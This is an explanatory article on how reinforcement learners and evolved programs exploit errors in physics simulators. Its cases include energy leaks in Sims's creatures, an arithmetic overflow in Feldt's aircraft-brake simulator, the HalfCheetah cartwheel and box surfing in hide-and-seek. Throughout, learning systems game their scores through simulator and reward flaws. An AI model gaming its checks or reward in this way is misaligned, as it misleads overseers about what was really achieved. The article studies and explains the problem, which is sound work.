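# Physics-simulator exploits by reinforcement learners and the sim-to-real gap

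## Why a learner finds the errors in its simulator

Sim-to-real transfer is a way of building robot controllers in which engineers train the controller in a computer simulation of the robot and its surroundings, then run it on the physical machine. It has produced four-legged robots that cross rough ground, arms that assemble parts and drones that beat human champions at racing (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*). A long-standing problem is that every simulation differs from the real world somewhere, and a training procedure that searches for the highest possible score sometimes gets that score by exploiting the difference. Behaviour that earns its score only because the simulator is wrong is called a simulator exploit, and it fails on a real robot.

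### Training by trial and score

Reinforcement learning is the most common way to train such controllers. At each moment a program receives readings from the robot's sensors, such as joint angles or a camera image, and issues an action, such as a set of motor commands. The rule that turns readings into actions is called the policy, and it is now usually a neural network with adjustable weights. After each action the training software returns a number, the reward. For a walking robot, a designer might add to the reward for forward speed, subtract a little for energy use and subtract a lot for a fall. An episode is one attempt, from a starting pose until the robot falls, finishes or runs out of time.

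Training tries to raise the expected return, which is the total reward of an average episode:

J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, R₀, R₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes late rewards count for less than early ones. E is the average over everything random, such as the starting pose. The algorithm runs many episodes, adjusts the weights to make actions that preceded high returns more likely, and repeats. The designer's intention affects learning only through the reward and the simulated world. If a movement that real physics forbids earns a higher return than walking, training shifts the policy towards that movement. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, state that a learner in simulation will use a flawed physics model whenever the flaw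 improves its score.

This procedure doesn't require a simulator, and some robots do learn on real hardware. The reasons to use simulation are mostly practical. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (Collins, Howard and Leitner, 2018) notes that simulated robots don't wear out or break, that many can run in parallel and often faster than real time, and that nobody has to buy or supervise them. Simulators have since become faster by using graphics processors to run thousands of robots at once. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports that one of them, Isaac Gym, gives speedups of a hundred to a thousand times over older pipelines. Humanoid robots can now learn to walk in a quarter of an hour of computing (*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, 2025). This speed also gives the search many more chances to find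 an error in the simulator.

### One time step of a physics engine

A physics engine computes how bodies move in the simulator. It cannot follow motion continuously, so it advances the simulated world in time steps, each often a few thousandths of a second long. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) divides the engine's work into three routines, which compute the motion of the robot's linked parts in the absence of contact, detect collisions, and compute contact forces. The *Computation* chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, a widely used engine, splits a step into 26 stages. In simplified form, they are as follows.

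1. From the joint positions, the engine computes where every body is and lists the pairs of shapes that touch, overlap or nearly touch. For each pair it records the size of the gap or overlap and the direction that would separate the two.
2. It adds up the forces that do not depend on contact: gravity, motors, springs, damping in the joints and the effects of rotation.
3. It computes contact forces that should keep bodies from passing through each other and should slow any sliding. All the forces together give the acceleration.
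4. It updates the velocities and then the positions.

In symbols, the engine solves M·a + c = τ + Jᵀf for the acceleration a. M holds the masses and inertias, c collects gravity and the rotational effects, τ the motor and other applied forces, and f the contact forces, which the matrix Jᵀ (unrelated to the return J) translates into forces at the joints. The standard update with a time step of length h is then

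new velocity = old velocity + h · a

new position = old position + h · new velocity

Both lines treat the acceleration as constant for the whole step, which causes the most trouble during contact. If a ball is falling at 5 metres per second and is 2 centimetres above the floor when a step of 0.01 seconds begins, it travels about 5 centimetres during the step. Unless the engine anticipates the contact, the ball ends some 3 centimetres inside the floor. With a step of 0.001 seconds the overlap cannot exceed about half a centimetre, but the simulation needs ten times as many steps. MuJoCo's manual calls the time step perhaps the most important setting under the user's control. A step that is too large makes the simulation unstable, and one that is too small wastes computing time. The time steps used in practice vary widely. For their comparison of engines, Collins and colleagues ran one simulator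 at 0.01 seconds but needed 0.0001 seconds for stable motion in MuJoCo.

When two simulated solids overlap, as the ball and the floor do here, the overlap is called interpenetration. Real solids cannot overlap, so the engine has to correct it. According to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), which presents a new engine, this correction accounts for most of the differences between simulators in realism, stability and speed. Under the strict rule for contact, the distance between two bodies is never negative, the force between them can only push, and at least one of these two quantities is always zero, because bodies that are apart do not push on each other. With friction included, solving for contact exactly belongs to a class of problems for which no known method is fast in every case, so engines approximate. Some model contact as a very stiff spring that resists the overlap, and *Validating Robotics Simulators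 on Real-World Impacts* (2021) points out that such springs need small time steps. MuJoCo drops the strict rule and allows small overlaps so that it can solve the problem quickly.

That trade-off has side effects. In MuJoCo, a body can be moving away from the floor while the floor still pushes on it, and it cannot begin to slip without also lifting slightly. Beker and colleagues call the two typical artifacts of such relaxed models lift-off and creep, the slow slide of an object that friction should hold in place. MuJoCo's developers argue that these are not simply errors, because real materials deform and a model of perfectly rigid bodies is also an approximation. *Physical AI* accepts this argument for a rubber fingertip but not for tight fits, where a soft contact model can let a part slide into a hole in which the real part would jam. The engine's accuracy therefore depends on the task,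 and a user who changes the task may encounter an error that did not matter before.

Contact detection is also imperfect. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which gave correct results in every test case. Engines can differ in many of the approximations they use, so their results disagree. In *PolySim* (2025), policies trained in Isaac Gym to make a simulated humanoid follow a prescribed motion succeeded every time in a second engine, Genesis, and one time in ten in MuJoCo. The comparison didn't include a real robot, so it cannot show which engine was more accurate, but at least one of them was wrong about something on which the policies depended.

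### Two gaps and where they come from

Roboticists use "reality gap" loosely for all of this. Aljalbout and colleagues separate two quantities. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, and its main parts are a gap in dynamics and a gap in perception:

G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ], averaged over states s and actions a from the real environment

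G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ], averaged over real states s

T gives the probabilities of the next state after the robot takes action a in state s, O gives the probabilities of what the sensors will read, and D is any measure of how far apart two such predictions lie. The performance gap, by contrast, belongs to one particular policy. It is the difference between that policy's expected return in the simulator and in reality:

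G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

The gap between simulated and real performance is a poor target on its own. A robot that stands still in both settings has a gap near zero, so any report of the gap has to include the real-world score.

The averages in the reality gap are taken over situations that occur in the real environment. A simulator that is accurate in all of those situations will have a small measured gap, even if it is badly wrong in some contorted pose that no working robot adopts. This matters for exploits because training isn't limited to ordinary poses.

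*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes walking policies trained inside neural networks instead of a physics engine. The networks had learned from 10,000 rows of recordings of a four-legged robot, and they predicted held-out recordings accurately. At most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall when the policies ran inside the networks, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes when physics replaced the networks. The recordings contained no falls, and the policies had moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a working policy. The networks' accuracy on the recordings did not indicate how accurate they would be in those states.

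The survey lists many causes, but four matter most. First, simulators reduce contact between surfaces to a few points and simplify friction, so a real object slips out of a grasp that held in simulation. Second, numerical integration, the step-by-step updating described above, adds a small error at every step, and these errors accumulate over a long task. Third, most simulators assume that a motor delivers torque instantly and in proportion to the command, whereas real motors lag, real gears have play, and a draining battery lowers the available torque. Fourth, simulators often model sensors by adding plain random noise to perfect readings, while a real depth camera loses data in patterns, for instance along the edges of objects.

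Collins and colleagues measured some of this directly. They tracked a real robot arm with 24 cameras, to within a millimetre, and gave the same commands to simulated copies in several engines. When one joint had to turn through 100 degrees, only the real arm reached exactly 100. They concluded that the simulators of 2018 modelled the arm's own motion well but its interactions with objects badly. Eight years later, *Physical AI* describes a similar division, with walking policies routinely transferring without further training on the real robot, and object handling being harder and usually involving some real data.

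### Why more search means more overestimate

Training compares very many policies and keeps the one that scores best in the simulator, so it tends to select policies whose scores are inflated by the simulator's errors. Those errors would do limited harm if they were as often unfavourable as favourable and the engineer tested only one policy.

Suppose two gaits are each truly worth 10, and the simulator scores each one either 5 too high or 5 too low, independently and with equal chance. Each score is right on average, but training keeps whichever gait scores higher. At least one gait scores 15 in three of the four equally likely outcomes, and both score 5 in the fourth, so the winner's average score is ¾ · 15 + ¼ · 5 = 12.5. With ten gaits, the chance that all ten score 5 is 1 in 1,024, and the winner scores 14.99 on average. Searching over more gaits therefore raises the overestimate from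 2.5 to almost 5, even though the simulator's accuracy and the gaits' true values are unchanged.

It stops at 5 here because the example caps the error at 5. A physics engine has no such cap, and exploiting a numerical error that adds energy to the simulation can earn far more reward than any gait that doesn't use one.

Muratore and colleagues call the overestimate the simulation optimization bias. They consider simulators whose parameters ξ (masses, friction, delays) come from a probability distribution, and a policy with weights θ that trains on n simulators from that distribution. The bias is

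E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

where Ĵₙ(θ) is the policy's average score over the n simulators. The first term is the winner's apparent score, 12.5 in the example with two gaits. The second is the best score that any policy truly earns, 10. The difference is never negative, because the average of a maximum is always at least as large as the maximum of the averages, a case of Jensen's inequality. The errors need not lean in the learner's favour for this to hold. Selection does the leaning.

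In the formula, a larger set of candidate policies raises the bias, and a larger n lowers it, because a gait that is lucky in one simulator is seldom lucky in all of them. Scoring the ten gaits by their average across 25 simulators with independent errors reduces the overestimate from almost 5 to about 1.5. Domain randomization, which trains a policy across many randomly varied simulators, relies partly on this effect. The guarantee holds only if reality resembles another draw from the same distribution of simulators. Adding simulators does not average out an error they all share.

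An inflated score does not by itself make the robot perform worse. In the example, every gait is truly worth 10, so the engineer loses no real performance by picking the one with the highest score. The robot performs worse when the highest-scoring gait is truly worth less than another. If a sound gait is worth 10 and scores 10, while a second gait that pushes a foot through the floor is worth 2 and scores 16, training picks the second and the robot loses 8 points of real performance. Muratore and colleagues call this loss the optimality gap and use an estimate of it to decide when training can stop.

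They also tried their policies on two real machines, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained on a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, solved both tasks in simulation. On the hardware, they failed in all but two of the ball trials, with 40 attempts per policy, and in every pole trial. Policies trained on randomized simulators transferred in most cases. These results fit the theory but don't show why the single-simulator policies failed. Those policies may have relied on a particular error in the simulator, or they may just have fitted too closely to one set of masses and delays.

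### Exploits, bad rewards and ordinary failures

That ambiguity runs through the literature, and three different faults often go by the same name. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from DeepMind, gathers around 60 examples of agents that met an objective as literally specified without achieving its purpose. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent turned the red block upside down. In another, a boat in a racing game circled to hit the same bonus targets repeatedly. In both cases the reward was badly chosen. The simulated physics need not contain any error, and a real arm that flipped a real block would collect the same reward.

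Another of their examples is a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The goal of moving forward was reasonable and the error was in the simulated ground, which makes this a simulator exploit. Krakovna and colleagues class both kinds of failure as misspecification because they count the training environment as part of the task's specification. That is sensible for a designer who wants to know what to double-check, but it hides the fact that the walker's slide would fail on a real floor, while flipping the block would still work on a real table.

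In an ordinary transfer failure, the learner exploits neither the reward nor the physics. In *PGDG* (2026), a two-armed robot trained in simulation handled real cardboard objects, with 40 trials per task. It used the strategy the researchers wanted, which often worked. Most failures were slips. The simulator treated the cardboard as rigid, but the real material compressed and its edges rounded, so the robot had less grip than in training.

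The difference between an ordinary sim-to-real failure and an exploit is a matter of degree, since a grip that works only on rigid cardboard already gets part of its simulated score from an error. A workable test is to imagine correcting the error and retraining the policy. The policy would relearn the same strategy with a firmer grip after an ordinary failure, but it would not relearn an exploit, because the corrected simulator would not reward it.

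*Physical AI* recommends a low-effort version of the test before any robot moves: replay successful runs with a smaller time step, tighter numerical tolerances or altered contact settings, and discard behaviour that no longer succeeds. The replay catches numerical artifacts but not missing physics, because cardboard modelled as rigid stays rigid at any time step.

Simulator errors can also count against a policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) tested more than ten robot policies on standard simulated benchmarks and found frequent cases in which a policy set an object down correctly but the contact computation flung it away, so the benchmark recorded a failure. Such errors make policies harder to compare, and during training they steer the search away from sound behaviour. Errors that favour the policy produce more striking examples because the search selects for them.

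This bears on an argument about advanced AI, that reality "hits back" at a learner with false beliefs about the world in a way it does not at one with bad goals. The sliding walker seems to support the argument, since its trick would have failed on a real floor, but it trained on a simulated floor and somebody had to notice the slide. Each robotics case therefore raises the question of whether reality corrected the learner's errors by itself, or whether people had to run the real trial, recognise the failure and repair the simulator.

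## Virtual creatures that drew energy from numerical errors

Evolutionary methods exposed simulator errors well before reinforcement learning became the usual way to train robot controllers. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of random candidates, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. The score, called fitness, serves the same purpose as a reward, so the search favours simulator errors just as reinforcement learning does.

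*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories about such searches that researchers had mostly shared by word of mouth. The editors chose 32 of 90 submitted anecdotes and made their contributors co-authors. The accounts are therefore largely first-hand, but the editors picked the most surprising ones, so the collection cannot show how often a search finds a bug. In several of the stories, the search found a way to gain energy from nothing.

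### Sims's block creatures

In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures made of jointed rigid blocks, with their bodies and controllers evolving together. Each creature had sensors, a network of simple mathematical functions (some of them oscillators) and simulated muscles that applied forces at the joints. A population usually held 300 creatures, the best fifth survived each generation, and a run lasted 50 to 100 generations. A run of that size included at most 30,000 creatures, a small search by current standards.

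To simulate water, Sims turned off gravity and added resistance to every moving surface. Fitness was swimming speed. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first computed motion with the simple Euler method, which worked well for typical movements. Some creatures then evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the energy from the resulting numerical integration errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

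### Why fast twitching pays

The simple, or explicit, Euler method computes each new value entirely from old ones:

new position = old position + h · old velocity

new velocity = old velocity + h · old acceleration

Here h is again the time step. The standard update in today's engines uses the new velocity in the first line instead of the old one.

A mass on a frictionless spring is the simplest model of a part that twitches back and forth. Let x be its displacement, v its velocity and ω its frequency in radians per second, so that its acceleration is −ω²x. Its energy per kilogram is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), and in real physics this never changes. Putting the explicit Euler update into the formula gives

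E_new = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²] = (1 + (ωh)²) · E

The cross terms cancel, so every step multiplies the energy by the same factor, which is always above 1. On a graph of v against ωx, the true motion follows a circle whose radius depends on the energy. Explicit Euler moves along the tangent, so it always lands slightly outside the circle.

The excess energy is tiny for slow movements and very large for fast ones. The table gives the energy after one simulated second as a multiple of the starting energy.

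| Frequency of the twitch | h = 0.01 s | h = 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|
| ω = 10 per second (1.6 swings a second) | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| ω = 50 per second (8 swings a second) | about 5 billion | 12 |

Friction normally hides this error. If damping slows the part by an acceleration of c times its velocity, its energy is multiplied at each step by 1 − hc + (ωh)², so the part gains energy only if ω²h is larger than c. With c = 1 per second and h = 0.01 seconds, the threshold is ω = 10 per second. A part that swings more slowly loses energy, much as it should, so a designer who watches ordinary movements sees nothing wrong. At ω = 50 per second, the part's energy still grows by a factor of about two billion in a second.

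Small parts were well suited to this because they could swing faster than large ones. Sims made muscle strength proportional to a part's cross-section, whereas mass grows with volume. The simulated water resisted the surface of the fast-moving part, which pushed the creature along.

Sims's published system had replaced explicit Euler with a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the forces several times within a step. It used an extra evaluation to estimate the error and adjust the step length. For the spring with ω = 50 and h = 0.01, the textbook fourth-order method loses about 2% of the energy in a second. The standard update in today's engines also prevents the energy from building up. It computes the new position from the new velocity, so the spring's energy fluctuates within each swing but doesn't grow over time, provided that ωh stays below 2.

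### Jumps, falls and the gaits that came after

The creatures that Sims evolved for jumping exploited an error in a different part of the simulator, the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the collision response threw it into the air. Other creatures moved by hitting themselves with their own paddles, because the simulator did not conserve momentum properly. The forces between two parts of a real animal's body cancel out, so it can't lift itself by clapping.

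Sims fixed these errors too. In the published version, the simulator shortened a time step whenever new overlaps exceeded a tolerance, and it gave zero fitness to creatures whose parts remained stuck inside each other. After the repairs, evolution produced swimmers with flippers, snake-like swimmers that moved in waves, and land creatures that crawled like inchworms or hopped. Lehman and colleagues report that these creatures did not violate the laws of physics, meaning that the known errors no longer supplied their energy. Nobody built them, and a real copy might have swum quite differently because the simulated water was a rough approximation that left out the motion of the fluid.

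Another of Sims's early results often appears alongside these, though it involved no physics error. He scored land creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to keep moving. When a creature's centre of mass drops by a metre, gravity supplies 9.8 joules per kilogram, enough for a speed of 4.4 metres per second. The simulation was correct, since a real tower would fall in the same way. The fault was in the scoring, which rewarded energy that the creature had at the start because of its height. Sims therefore let each creature collapse and settle before measuring its speed.

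A later researcher, Peter Krcah, made a similar mistake when evolving jumping creatures. He first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity, and some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. The scores of some tall creatures improved almost tenfold, but when Krcah watched them, he saw that they were not jumping. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and they toppled over, swinging the foot of the pole into the air.

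### Soft robots that shrank to get a longer time step

By 2001 several researchers had repeated Sims's work on ordinary PCs, and Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (2001) showed how to use off-the-shelf physics engines for it. Energy errors appeared again in new forms. *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) replaced the rigid blocks with soft cells. Each robot occupied part of a grid that had room for 1,000 cells by default. Some cells swelled and shrank by 20% like muscle, while others were passive and either soft or stiff. Fitness was the distance the centre of mass travelled in ten muscle cycles.

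To save computing time, the simulator assumed, as a rule of thumb, that bodies with fewer cells were more stable, and gave them longer time steps. According to Lehman and colleagues, robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long time steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out, and the robots moved quickly across the floor by vibrating.

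The push supplies energy because the engine calculates it from the overlap at the start of each step. Suppose a 1-kilogram body moving downwards at 1 metre per second is just touching the ground when a step of 0.01 seconds begins. There is no overlap yet, so the engine applies no force, and the body sinks 1 centimetre without slowing. If the engine uses a contact spring of 10,000 newtons per metre of overlap, pressing it in that far takes ½ · 10,000 · 0.01² = 0.5 joules. In an accurate simulation, that energy would come from the body's kinetic energy, which is also 0.5 joules, and the body would come to rest at exactly that depth.

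In the faulty simulation, the body reaches the same depth without meeting any resistance, so it is still moving at 1 metre per second. It has 0.5 joules of kinetic energy, plus 0.5 joules stored in a spring that it did no work to compress. If the engine computes the rest of the bounce exactly, and there is no gravity or damping, the body leaves the ground with 1 joule, at about 1.4 metres per second.

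The same rule applies as for the twitching spring. A spring of stiffness k under a mass m has ω² = k/m, and sinking undetected for a full time step h multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)². In this example ω is 100 per second and h is 0.01 seconds, so the energy doubles. This is the worst case, because a body that starts the step a little above the ground sinks less. Averaged over all starting heights from which the body reaches the ground within the step, the gain is a third as large. With a step of 0.001 seconds, even the worst case adds only 1%. Because the energy gained per bounce rises with the square of the time step, a robot that lengthened the step by shedding cells could gain a great deal from each collision with the floor.

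Cheney's group increased the damping at ground contact, which removes energy from each bounce. They also raised the minimum number of cells and adjusted the time-step formula to reduce sinking. None of these changes rules out undetected overlap.

*Unshackling Evolution* doesn't mention the exploit, but it describes a gait named Jitter, in which a robot bounces its rear end up and down to push itself forward. Jitter never evolved when distance alone determined fitness, but appeared when the researchers also penalized robots for their cells, their muscle or the connections between cells. One of these rules multiplied the distance by the share of the grid left empty, so a robot with 400 of the 1,000 cells kept 60% of its score. Penalizing cells favors smaller robots, as does the time-step error. This doesn't show that Jitter is an exploit, since simulated muscles can power a bounce without a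 numerical error, and the repairs may well have come before the published runs. Replaying the gait with a smaller time step would show whether it depends on the error. This check is possible because Cheney and colleagues archived every evolved robot and the source code.

### An aircraft brake that overflowed

Numerical errors can also hide a force instead of adding one. In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt used evolution to write programs that brake aircraft as they land. The aircraft hooks a cable that unwinds from two drums, and the program decides how hard to brake the drums. According to *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), the system had to stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres. The force on the cable had to stay below 360 kilonewtons, and the pilot's deceleration below 2.8 times gravity.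 A program collected penalty points for breaking or approaching these limits, and a perfect program scored zero.

Feldt expected a long search, but Lehman and colleagues report that evolution produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he turned to the simulator, where the fault was in the calculation of the force when the hook catches the cable. Some number formats return to zero when a value grows too large, as when a 16-bit counter reaches 65,535 and starts again from 0. The evolved programs braked so violently that the computed force overflowed in this way, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. A zero force puts no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, so a program that would have torn the aircraft apart received a perfect score.

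Lehman and colleagues don't describe the repair, but Feldt's published results suggest that the problem was hard. He tested 80 evolved programs on 10,000 simulated landings each. The best failed 392 times and the average about 1,300 times. In the same paper, he insisted that the environment used to score programs must be free from errors because it is a "single point of failure" for everything the search produces.

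Feldt's next study, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), examined 400 evolved programs and found that none had exceeded the limit on cable force. Feldt suggested that the specified cable might be stronger than necessary and that a cheaper one might do. That inference is reasonable if the simulator computes the force correctly, but a simulator that understated the force could produce the same pattern, and the cheaper cable could then snap.

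Feldt also applied this accidental discovery to software testing, since engineers can deliberately use a search that is good at finding inputs that break a program. His doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, reports a search system that found tests exposing faults both in a piece of software and in its specification. Sims had warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any energy leak, even one due to rounding, and he considered this an amusing but not necessarily practical way to debug a simulator.

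### How people found the errors

None of these creatures or brake programs ran on a physical machine, so no physical test could expose the errors. People found them because they already knew roughly what real physics allows. Sims inspected the most successful creatures of each run, and a block that shoots through water by twitching is easy to recognise as wrong. Feldt had only the scores, and he became suspicious because they were too good, too early, for a problem he knew to be difficult. Both signs appear only when an exploit has an extreme effect, and an error that made a swimmer 10% faster or a brake slightly gentler would have looked like progress.

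Repairs seem to have worked when the loophole was narrow. During the development of NERO, a video game in which players train simulated robots, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb vertical walls. The cause was a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine the developers used. After the developers fixed it, the robots went around the walls.

The computer scientist William Punch had a worse experience working with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for the arrangement with the least energy. It put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model to forbid this and reran the search, but the new answer broke a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

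## The cartwheeling cheetah and the hide-and-seek players

During the 2010s, reinforcement learning researchers came to compare their algorithms on a shared set of simulated tasks, many of which run in MuJoCo. In one, HalfCheetah, the agent has to run as fast as it can. The agent's body is a flat outline of a running animal, with a torso about a metre long, one front leg, one back leg and six motors. It moves only in a vertical plane, so it can pitch forwards or backwards but cannot fall sideways.

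An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, even if the agent falls. The reward at each step is the agent's forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for motor effort. A score of 10,000 therefore means an average speed of about 10 metres per second, roughly that of a human sprinter.

### Tuning a learner called PETS

In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) studied a learner called PETS on HalfCheetah and four other tasks. PETS learns to predict what the simulator will do and uses those predictions to plan its actions, whereas most reinforcement learners adjust a policy directly.

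1. In the first trial, the cheetah moves at random, and PETS records each state, the action taken and the state that followed.
2. PETS trains several neural networks on these records. Each network predicts the next state together with a margin of uncertainty.
3. Before every action, PETS draws some 500 random sequences of 30 actions and uses the networks to estimate the reward of each. It keeps the best tenth, draws new sequences that resemble them, and goes through five such rounds.
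4. It carries out the first action of the resulting plan in MuJoCo, then plans again from the new state.
5. After the trial, PETS adds the new records to the old ones and trains the networks further.

When PETS tries a plan in MuJoCo that relies on an error in the networks, the plan fails, and the failure becomes training data that corrects the networks. MuJoCo therefore takes the place of the real world for PETS, so nothing in the procedure corrects MuJoCo's errors in simulating real physics.

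Learners like PETS have many settings that a person normally chooses, such as how quickly the networks learn or how far ahead the planner looks. Zhang and colleagues let a program choose them. One of their methods, population-based training, runs 40 copies of the learner at once with different settings. Every five trials, copies of the best fifth, with their recorded experience, replace the worst fifth, and the program changes the copies' settings, usually slightly. This adds a second search on top of the planner's, and both searches are for higher scores in the same engine.

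The researchers expected the agents to learn to move right, then walk, then run. Some instead learned to cartwheel continuously, which was much faster than running. When the program tuned the networks' training settings, the five best learners averaged around 50,000 points, equivalent to 50 metres per second or 180 kilometres per hour. Some went so fast that the engine's numbers overflowed. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a warning from MuJoCo's log that an acceleration had become huge, infinite or "not a number" after 40.42 simulated seconds.

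### Falling as the way in

Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant with backtracking, which saves the best learners from all of training and regularly replaces poor performers with them. They wanted to prevent the sudden drops in score that are common in reinforcement learning. When they used it to tune the planner, the agents reliably learned to run fast, and most finished at around 10,000 points without discovering the cartwheel.

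According to the researchers, a cheetah has to stumble before it can learn to cartwheel. While it is stumbling, it scores worse than one that runs cleanly, so backtracking replaces it with an earlier, steadier runner before it learns the cartwheel. Ordinary population-based training compares learners only with the others in the current population, so a clumsy learner has more time to develop the move.

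This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking. Random search, which tries 40 fixed settings and has no backtracking, also left most agents at around 10,000 points when it tuned the planner. The cartwheel may have been hard to find with those settings. Even if backtracking did suppress it, backtracking would also suppress a sound technique that starts badly, because it can't distinguish one from an exploit.

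### Is the cartwheel an exploit?

Zhang and colleagues describe the cartwheel as a new gait, and also write that their algorithm discovered a bug that allows unlimited speed. Cartwheeling itself breaks no rule, because the reward is for forward speed, whatever the gait. A real machine that cartwheeled down a track would earn it too. If the designers wanted running, the fault lies in the reward, as it did with the upside-down Lego block.

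The speed is harder to judge. In the standard task the friction coefficient is 0.4, so the floor can push the body forward with an average force of at most 0.4 times its weight, which allows an acceleration of 3.9 metres per second squared. A body that accelerated at this rate from rest for 50 seconds would average 98 metres per second and score about 98,000. A score of 50,000 is within that limit, so it doesn't prove that the engine created energy or momentum.

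But the simulation leaves out much of what would slow a real machine. The standard task has no air resistance, and its motors deliver full torque however fast the joints turn. The time step is also a problem. A body rolling at 50 metres per second on a radius of half a metre turns 100 radians per second, or 57 degrees in each 0.01-second step. The engine checks for contact once per step, so a limb can pass through much of its contact with the floor between checks. Cheney's soft robots got their free energy from undetected overlaps of this kind.

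The cartwheel is thus a legitimate movement in a simplified world, but its highest speeds probably also depend on numerical errors. Zhang and colleagues do not report replaying it with a smaller time step, so it is unclear how much of the speed comes from these errors. An overflow produced the perfect score in Feldt's brake simulator, but here the overflow stopped the learner's training after the points had accumulated. It alerted the researchers only because the speed was extreme.

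### What the score measures

Zhang and colleagues report that, compared with an expert's settings, automatic tuning improved the final score about tenfold on HalfCheetah and by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot. The comparison is a fair test of the tuning, because the program did find settings that raised the score. But the tenfold gain partly reflects how fast the engine lets the cheetah run, so it is weak evidence that the learner controls a running body ten times better.

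Lambert and colleagues similarly concluded that researchers had tracked record scores on MuJoCo tasks for years and had come to treat those scores as a substitute for real-world performance, which left progress open to gaming. They called for new simulators and tasks closer to real applications.

One of the co-authors returned to the cheetah in the Interconnects essay *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*. He argues that the gap between simulation and reality prevents some of the most exploitative behaviour in robotics, partly because physical machines respond far more slowly than computers. Software that acts on digital systems, such as email or bank accounts, lacks this protection because its training environment can be the same as the real one. His argument assumes that somebody eventually runs the behaviour on a physical robot. Nobody had a physical HalfCheetah, so the gap did not prevent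 inflated scores.

Researchers still use HalfCheetah. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a version with a deliberate loophole, which an agent can trigger only by combining high forward speed with a low front tip. In another simulated task with a planted bonus, the researchers measure performance by the reward without the bonus, so they can tell how much of a score is spurious. Zhang and colleagues could not tell this for the cartwheel.

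### Agents that rode on boxes

Two years before the cheetah study, researchers at the AI company OpenAI found that agents playing against each other could exploit simulator errors. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The arena contained walls, boxes and two ramps, and agents could grab objects or lock them in place. The hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers' scores were the reverse. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game.

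Neither team was rewarded for using objects, but both learned to use them. After about 25 million games the hiders built shelters from boxes. After another 75 million the seekers climbed in with ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there. Baker and colleagues expected that to be the last strategy. But at around 380 million games the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, which the researchers named box surfing. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the hiders began locking every box in advance at 458 million games.

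Box surfing is possible because the action for moving applies a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. On the floor, this force stands in for walking, in which a real body pushes backwards against the ground. The force still acts when the agent is on top of a box, and if the agent is holding the box, the box moves with it. A robot standing on a crate cannot tow the crate by pulling on it, because the pull and the push from its feet cancel out. Sims's creatures broke the same rule when they moved by hitting themselves with their own paddles. Box surfing need not have involved any error in MuJoCo's contact calculations, since the developers had supplied a force that no real agent could produce.

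Box surfing is an exploit by the test of whether a behavior disappears after correcting the error and retraining the agents. If agents could push themselves only while standing on the ground, seekers could not surf, and hiders would have no reason to lock every box to prevent surfing. Two of the six strategies, surfing and locking every box, therefore depend on a mistake in the environment. Baker and colleagues present both as further rounds of tool use, but later in the paper they list surfing among the agents' exploits of "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment".

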